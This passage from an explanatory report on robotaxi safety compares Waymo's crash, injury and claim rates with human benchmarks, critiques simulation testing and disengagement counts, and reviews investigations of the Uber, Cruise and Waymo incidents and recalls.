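Several of the same researchers have since proposed an independent safety test based on the method. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how they make simulated drivers crash like real ones. Each driver has a small chance of temporarily failing to notice one of the six nearest road users. The researchers adjust how often different errors occur until the types of simulated crashes match those in real crash statistics.

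In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the software in Feng and colleagues' car, had about 3,010, roughly a thousand times as many. The test also exposed failures the researchers had not anticipated, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers fixed after hearing about them.

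These results show that the test can find faults, but they are weak evidence that it can measure rare ones, because Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles. At that rate, ordinary simulation would produce about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles, enough to estimate the crash rate with a standard error of 10%. The 2025 preprint *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that its estimate took about 3,500 runs and 936 hours of computing.

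A commercial robotaxi would be harder to test with this method. The method decides which manoeuvres are dangerous by predicting how likely each is to end in a crash, using a model of human driving in place of the tested car. If the car has a fault that no human driver shares, the predicted crash risk can be close to zero in the situation where the car fails. The trained traffic will then rarely create that situation, and the estimate can miss the fault, just as it missed half the failures in the earlier example.

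The close match with Michigan's crash rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tuned the simulation to reproduce real crashes. The match shows that the tuning worked, but not that the simulated drivers would react correctly to a car that drives unlike a person. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected to validating a whole car in simulation for this reason. Liu and colleagues also had no real data to check the simulated speeds, traffic density and waiting times against.

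More runs cannot correct a wrong traffic model. If real drivers cut in recklessly twice as often as the simulated ones, and all the car's crashes follow such cut-ins, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, even if the standard error is small. To see how much such an error matters, testers can recalculate the weights with a different frequency of reckless cut-ins and get a new estimate from the same runs.

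### Empty searches, unrealistic failures and duplicates

A search may find no failure because none exists or because the search was not good enough, as Lee and colleagues say of the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no near collision. Three million random simulations without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate in the simulated traffic is below one in a million. A guided search of the same size can't support such a bound, because its runs are not a random sample.

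A search that finds some failures may miss others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that falsification tends to settle on a single failure, such as the most severe, and leave others unexplored. Testers can check for this by planting known faults, as engineers do to estimate how many defects remain.

Many of the failures that searches find would hardly ever happen. The most direct remedy is to score scenarios by their likelihood, as adaptive stress testing does, but the scores come from a model that can be wrong. In some of Lee and colleagues' simulated encounters, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Real pilots get a warning about nearby traffic before that point, which makes such a blunder less likely. The simulator left out the warning,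 so it overestimated how likely these encounters were.

Testers can also restrict the search to realistic behaviour. CrashSim, the generator in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. This makes the search less likely to produce absurd driving. But the real crashes were between people, so a search that follows them too closely may miss situations that are dangerous only for an automated car.

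Duplicates are a problem mainly because someone has to examine each failure. Lee and colleagues grouped the failures they found by hand, into categories such as high turn rates and pilots who at first did the opposite of what the system advised. Most near collisions had several causes, so an encounter could belong to more than one group. Programs can group failures faster, using features such as the angle and speed of impact, but two crashes that look alike may have different causes. Developers can often check whether two crashes share a cause by fixing the fault behind one and running the other again.

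## Crash rates of vehicles in service

The accuracy of a simulated crash rate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Vehicles in service drive in real traffic, so dividing their number of crashes by the distance they have driven gives their crash rate without a model of other drivers. The difficulty is finding a human crash rate to compare it with.

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, because other robotaxi companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes on US public roads that involve automation of Level 2 or higher, but the agency mainly wanted to find defects and did not ask for mileage.

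### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates, partly because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both had to report every Cruise crash. Removing these left 977 incidents. The study excluded another 239 because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or the event was not really a crash, such as a parking gate's arm touching the car. It also excluded two with incomplete narratives, which left 736 crashes.

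Companies had to report any physical contact, while human drivers often don't report crashes with real damage. The researchers therefore read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They counted the 80 crashes where they answered "yes" and the 79 where they answered "maybe", which together make up 22% of the 736. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver on board.

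The human rate is the number of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, divided by federal estimates of mileage. It excludes motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
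| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

If crashes are independent, a count of 64 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, far below the human rate. Austin's two crashes give an interval of 0.4 to 13, so the fleet there could be much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. In San Francisco the interval is 1.0 to 2.3, with its upper end just below the human rate of 2.40.

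The overall human crash rate is weighted toward the places where people drive most, and Waymo's miles are distributed differently. Applying each area's human rate to Waymo's mileage there gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the difference in where the miles were driven hardly affects the result.

The estimates for categories with fewer crashes are less certain. Waymo's rate of running into the car ahead was 91% lower than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, with an uncertainty interval that just includes no difference. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this is based on three crashes and the interval is very wide. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, excluding seven crashes of unknown severity. Counting all seven as injury crashes would reduce the difference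 to about 72%.

### How much depends on the reporting threshold

The judgement about which crashes a person would report greatly affects the result. Before the researchers applied this filter, the sample contained 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. That is about 7.4 per million miles, 83% more than the human rate of police-reported crashes. Using the unfiltered figure to argue that the cars are dangerous would mean comparing scratched bumpers with crashes serious enough for a police report.

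The researchers checked their judgement against the federal data, which noted police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those they had rejected. They concluded that their count was probably conservative, because the police were not involved in many of the crashes they included. But they had rejected most of the crashes, and 16% of those is about 92. By these percentages, the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted.

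If 16% of Waymo's driverless crashes were also wrongly rejected, adding these 49 crashes to the 64 would raise the rate to about 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate. The size of the difference therefore depends on the coding, but Waymo's rate is probably lower than the human rate either way.

Another weakness of the narratives is that the companies write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the same kind of federal reports. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle from the narrative in only seven of them. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but IIHS also used narratives to decide which vehicle struck the other.

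Jang then used the recorded contact points to study rear-end crashes that met a severity threshold based on injury, towing or airbags. Driverless vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since each two-car rear-end crash has one striking driver and one struck driver. This supports IIHS's finding without relying on the narratives. Jang compared only the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage, so the result does not show how often the vehicles crash.

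Towing is also a poor measure of severity. In Jang's data, the automated vehicle was the only one towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. A fleet operator will send a tow truck for a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers used the same federal reports but concentrated on injuries and airbag deployments, which depend less on judgement. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of them. Human Progress reports that injury crashes were 96% less frequent at intersections than with human drivers, 92% less frequent with pedestrians and 82% less frequent with cyclists. The paper passed peer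 review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

Waymo repeats the analysis as its mileage grows. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), the total was over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. In September, Waymo updated its safety page to cover 271.3 million miles driven through the end of June in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash numbers below are calculated from the percentages and differences on that page.

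| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Front-to-rear crashes, in which a Waymo car hits another vehicle or is hit from behind, now account for about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of these crashes against 169 expected, a 48% reduction, and 15 injury crashes at intersections against 404 expected. This difference is plausible because a self-driving car programmed to drive cautiously can avoid running a red light but can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

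Waymo's researchers chose the methods and wrote the papers, but anyone can download the mileage, crash identifiers and human benchmark data and repeat the calculation. An expert interviewed for The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* said that outside analysis would be more credible. IIHS has since done some, although it also had to get the driverless mileage from Waymo.

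### Why the human benchmarks differ

Waymo and IIHS used very different human crash rates. The next table gives injury crashes per million miles. The third column divides IIHS's rates by 0.68 to adjust for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

| Area | IIHS's human rate | Adjusted for unreported crashes | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 |
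|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, unreported crashes account for almost the whole difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high as IIHS's after adjusting for those crashes. This is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo's method divides the map into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by how many miles Waymo's cars drove there. Busy central streets have more crashes per mile, so this weighting raises the benchmark.

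Waymo's method is fairer in principle, because a taxi on crowded streets should be compared with human drivers on crowded streets. But more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes are in San Francisco, so the headline figure depends heavily on how accurately the method estimates human mileage in each cell.

A harsh test is to apply IIHS's unadjusted human crash rates, which make no allowance for unreported crashes, to Waymo's newer mileage in these four areas. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 380 injury crashes, while Waymo had about 175. The reduction falls to about 54%, but a difference this large is still hard to explain by the choice of benchmark alone.

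Time of day probably biases the comparison against Waymo, if it biases it at all. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may drive more at night, or they may have more trouble in the dark, but it is impossible to tell which from these figures because the human mileage data are annual averages.

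The speed limits where the crashes occurred also differ. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the comparison gives little information about winter driving.

### Empty cars

A crash puts fewer people at risk of injury when the car is empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers on board.

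Jang estimated the effect of empty vehicles on injury rates. Among crashes above the severity threshold, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. When only occupied driverless vehicles were counted, the share was 44%. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the difference in injuries per crash. This does not mean that they account for 42% of Waymo's reduction in injuries per mile.

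Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its rate of airbag crashes was 82% below the human benchmark, the same reduction as for injury crashes, which makes the airbag comparison especially useful. The comparison does not adjust for unreported human crashes, and doing so would probably make the difference larger. It still depends on the human benchmark for each place.

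An empty seat in a robotaxi benefits society because nobody is there to be injured. But if empty robotaxis add traffic, they may cause crashes that otherwise would not have happened, and a crash rate per mile does not measure that effect.

### Which human driver?

Both benchmarks represent average driving, so they are the right comparison for estimating how injuries would change if Waymo's cars replaced ordinary traffic. They are less useful for judging whether the cars match a careful and competent driver. Waymo has compared its software with a simulated attentive driver, NIEON, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for real attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

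Insurance claims allow a comparison that is stricter in some ways. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, in which someone outside the policy demands compensation for damage or injury. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of the follow-up study, which covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

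| Human benchmark | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of the newest vehicles | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The newest vehicles, from model years 2018 to 2021, often have automatic emergency braking and other driver assistance. Based on these figures, their human drivers had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so modern equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

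Insurance claims don't depend on whether a crash met the threshold for a police report, and unlike crash counts, they reflect who was liable. But whether a claim is filed also depends on people's choices, and insurance records are harder for outsiders to get than crash reports. Waymo staff co-wrote both studies.

Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. A report on robotaxis in New York concluded that Waymo had 1.5 times the rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes of the city's for-hire drivers, but fewer injury crashes overall. The newsletter Changing Lanes disputes the finding. With so few serious crashes, chance alone can produce a difference of this size. For example, if a fleet as safe as the for-hire drivers were expected to have two serious crashes, it would have about a one-in-three chance of having three or more, which is a rate at least 1.5 times as high. Waymo also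 says there is no publicly verifiable source of ride-hailing drivers' crashes and mileage that covers a wide range of outcomes.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and elsewhere have agreed on good practice for such studies in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that, under the checklist, analysts should align crashes and mileage on both sides of the comparison, taking account of geography, road type, operating conditions and ODD. They should also report results in crashes per mile, because differences in miles per crash are hard to interpret. For example, going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, but the same increase from 750,000 to a million reduces it by only a quarter.

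A common mistake is to compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles has done as well as they did, yet its rate looks twice as high when compared with one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, Americans had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The RAND report's figure of 190 per 100 million miles is a rate of crashes, so it is too low a benchmark for a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles.

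Two of the IIHS study's three authors helped write the checklist, along with several Waymo researchers. The IIHS and Waymo studies therefore share some methodological choices, so their agreement is not fully independent. But they use different benchmarks and crash definitions, as the San Francisco figures show.

### What the record shows about deaths

IIHS found that 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have been in about one fatal crash during the 50 million miles of the IIHS study. It was in none, which is little evidence of whether its fatal crash rate is lower or higher than that of human drivers.

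At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal Waymo crashes from that period. In San Francisco, an empty Waymo car was in a collision with at least five other vehicles, and in Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car. A pedestrian died in a third crash involving a Waymo car in Dallas in August 2026, after the period ended. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three, but a fair comparison has to include crashes where Waymo was not at fault because the human rate also includes crashes where the driver was not at fault.

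If those two were the only fatal crashes up to June, Waymo had about a third as many as expected at the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and the confidence interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes to 20% more. The result is encouraging but does not establish a lower death rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

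The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. With three crashes against 58 expected, the interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be about 90%. But Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" when it can't obtain the report in time, so the count could rise.

Deaths have not necessarily fallen by the same 95%. Waymo's definition of a serious crash includes fatal ones, so the San Francisco and Arizona crashes should be two of its three. Among human drivers, by these benchmarks, only about one serious crash in ten is fatal. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's serious crashes are more likely to be fatal, but they illustrate why a proxy can mislead, as in the earlier example of a car that crashes rarely but kills more pedestrians.

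The software also changed throughout the period. Waymo pools all its driverless miles since 2020 because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. The total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and the fleet drove about 100 million more in the first half of 2026, or 37% of the new total. Human drivers would have been in about two fatal crashes over those 100 million miles. Even if Waymo had none, a fleet with the human rate would have an 11% chance of the same result. Waymo also used more than one version during those six months, so each version drove only part of that distance.

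Pooled crash data show how much harm the fleet has caused so far, but they are less informative about the version people will ride in tomorrow. IIHS found 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, which might be an improvement, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. A dangerous update could also go unnoticed in the pooled rate for some time, since doubling the fleet's crash rate for a month would barely change an average over several years.

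### Counts that cannot support a comparison

Without mileage, crash totals are almost useless for judging safety. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but Waymo also had many more cars there in 2025. Even rates per mile can be hard to compare across years, because reporting rules change. The newspaper gives Waymo's overall rate as 57 reported crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for property damage in June 2025, so part of that drop may come from minor crashes that companies no longer have to report.

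Disengagements are an even weaker measure of safety. A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off or a test driver takes over. California requires companies that test with a driver on board to report their disengagements and test mileage every year. Drivers take over for many reasons, so the count depends partly on when a company tells them to intervene. In an invented example, company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 100 times in 100,000 miles. Only one of those interventions prevents a crash. Company B tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems likely. Over the same distance, they intervene ten times and prevent five crashes. Company B reports a tenth as many disengagements, although its cars would have crashed five times as often without a driver.

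A company can also lower its disengagement count by testing on easy roads, or raise it by deliberately looking for difficult ones. Human drivers have no disengagements to serve as a benchmark. Once a car has no test driver to take over, the count cannot cover the service that the public uses. Disengagement reports are still useful to engineers who examine why each disengagement happened.

Tesla has published figures for miles driven per crash with its driver-assistance system in use. That system is Level 2, so the figures measure a human and a machine together, and a driver who prevents a crash improves the machine's record. The figures also depend on where the system is used. If people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in towns, and drive equally far on each, they average 2.5 crashes per million miles. A system that is as safe as people on each kind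 of road, but does 90% of its driving on motorways, would average 1.3 and appear to prevent nearly half of all crashes.

Tesla also runs robotaxis, but comparing their crash rate with that of human drivers would require driverless mileage by place and time. In Austin, the robotaxis stopped running at 10 p.m. until autumn 2026, when Tesla extended their hours to 11 p.m., so a fair human benchmark would exclude driving later in the night.

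Crash rates differ between companies, so Waymo's results can't be used to show that another company's vehicles are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Level 4 robotaxis from Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per mile than the human benchmark over roughly a million miles, while Cruise's had significantly more over roughly three-quarters of a million.

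### What IIHS wants regulators to collect

Mileage is the largest gap in the federal data. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised miles. They also want to know who or what was in control immediately before each impact. The current data show only that the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and do not distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only gives it guidance.

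Their other requests would make the crash reports easier to use. NHTSA could mark one primary record for each crash, limit how much of a narrative companies may black out, and adopt the same codes for crash type and injury that it uses in its databases of crashes by human drivers. It would also help to standardize descriptions of damage, because one company may use "minor damage" for a scratch and another for a crushed door. States should record the coordinates of every crash, which California's data often lack.

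IIHS also asked for an identifier that links all the reports of one crash, even when they come from different companies. Jang found that the existing identifier does this for 149 groups of Cruise and General Motors reports and 139 groups from Waymo and its contractor Transdev, and missed only five pairs among 2,668 incidents. Linking reports may therefore be a smaller problem than IIHS thought.

The 2025 amendment has reduced the number of trivial reports, but human drivers still don't report many of their crashes, so researchers will have to keep adjusting for the difference in reporting. The three IIHS researchers read hundreds of crash narratives to analyze 50 million miles of driving, and their result appeared 19 months after the period it covers. Waymo's fleet drove twice that distance in the first half of 2026. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026),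 the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously.

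## What crash investigations and recalls revealed

Investigators examine individual crashes to find causes that a crash rate doesn't show. They look at what the sensors detected, what the software did with that information and what the company had tested beforehand. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause and makes recommendations, but does not assign blame. NHTSA investigates possible defects, and manufacturers must file a report with it when they recall a product. Robotaxi companies usually own their cars, so most of their recalls are software updates.

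### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

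| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's label for the woman | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
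| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as an object that had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily across the road. The software's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

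Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Such braking is a real danger, and Cruise later filed a recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, because unexpected braking could cause vehicles close behind to hit its cars. Uber's software delayed braking if avoiding a collision needed more than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than a set limit. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it did not brake hard to soften the impact. Rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to just over 30, because of the limit on how fast braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been just over 20 mph.

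The operator was the last safeguard, but she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

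A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road would probably have exposed the fault. Uber already had suitable dummies, and used them to train its *operators* to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this. A simpler test would have been to change an object's label and check whether the predicted path stayed the same. Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents did not reveal the problem. Another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the car had not hit a pedestrian in any.

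Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With the braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test with a real car and a dummy, the car also either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

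Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It then left Volvo's braking system active, removed the delay, made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and put two people in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows that the repair works for the case that prompted it, but it is weak evidence about other cases, just as a neural network's success on images added to its training data is weak evidence about how it handles other images.

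### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) builds a timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show the company in the best possible light.

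| Seconds from impact | What happened | What the Cruise software did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal | Predicts that she will clear its lane in time, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, in front of an approaching Nissan | Has predicted crossing paths for her and the Nissan, but does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Continues at about 18 mph, and soon loses track of her |
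| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake, although braking at once would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | She is still in the lane | Brakes and steers for an unidentified obstacle |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel runs over her | Wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.8 | The robotaxi stops | Starts to pull over a twentieth of a second later |
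| 8.8 | It stops again after dragging her about 20 feet | Has reacted to a slipping wheel, without detecting a person |

The software was designed to leave the traffic lane after some collisions, to reduce risk and disruption. That is often sensible after a side impact between two cars, but in this crash the manoeuvre added to the woman's injuries. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again. Koopman's second paper on the crash, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), points out that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for their confirmation.

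Engineers could now build a test that reproduces this crash, but they would have to choose its details carefully. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the hazard as a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". According to Koopman, however, the woman was at least partly on the robotaxi's bonnet before it ran over her, so a test with a dummy lying on the road would omit part of what happened. A more general test would simulate many ordinary collisions, delete the pedestrian from the software's object list at the moment of impact, and check that the car stays where it is. This test would reveal the danger without engineers having to anticipate the Nissan's role in the crash.

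Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed the part that detects collisions. It said a car with the update would have remained stationary. The update did not address the late braking or the failure to anticipate the first collision. Koopman considers both important because a robotaxi will inevitably meet dangerous situations caused by others.

Cruise also withheld information about the dragging, which more than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew about by the time the company was talking to regulators and reporters. It showed journalists a video that ended at the impact. When Cruise tried to show NHTSA the full video, technical problems kept the agency from seeing the dragging. Cruise sent the agency a copy the same day, but its written report left the dragging out, as did another report ten days after the crash. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.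 In 2024, Cruise admitted to providing a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a release from the US Attorney's Office.

This also matters for the crash statistics, because IIHS and Jang both relied on narratives that companies write. Anyone who coded this crash from Cruise's first report would have recorded that a human driver knocked a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path and the robotaxi braked hard.

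### Waymo and the school buses

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, with some exceptions on divided roads. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August.

The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. That feature still worked as designed, but the new release changed the predictions it received about what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. In the earlier packing line example, a gentler conveyor similarly caused trouble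 for an unchanged robot arm.

The first known case of a Waymo car failing to wait for a school bus was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that the cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, but no collisions.

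A regression test could have caught this fault if it had kept running after the car stopped for the bus, because the fault appeared only while the car was waiting. The recall report does not list the school bus tests that the August release had passed.

The update did not end the problem. By the time the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026, Waymo had received at least four more violations in Austin, as CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. One incident on 12 January had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker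 answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone would not have found this failure, because the car stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer. Tests would also have to cover the remote workers, the images they see and the time they have to reply.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI failures, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and is not a finding of fault. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the update, so the update did not eliminate them. They may still have become rarer, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and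 the later incidents may cover a much longer period.

Some incidents may also predate the August release, in which case the fault behind the recall cannot have caused them. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations by Waymo cars in a count that began in May 2025, three months before the release.

### The child in Santa Monica

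On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to Land Line's summary, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and hurried across the road between two of them. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries. Remote staff called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, roughly as Koopman had wanted Cruise to do.

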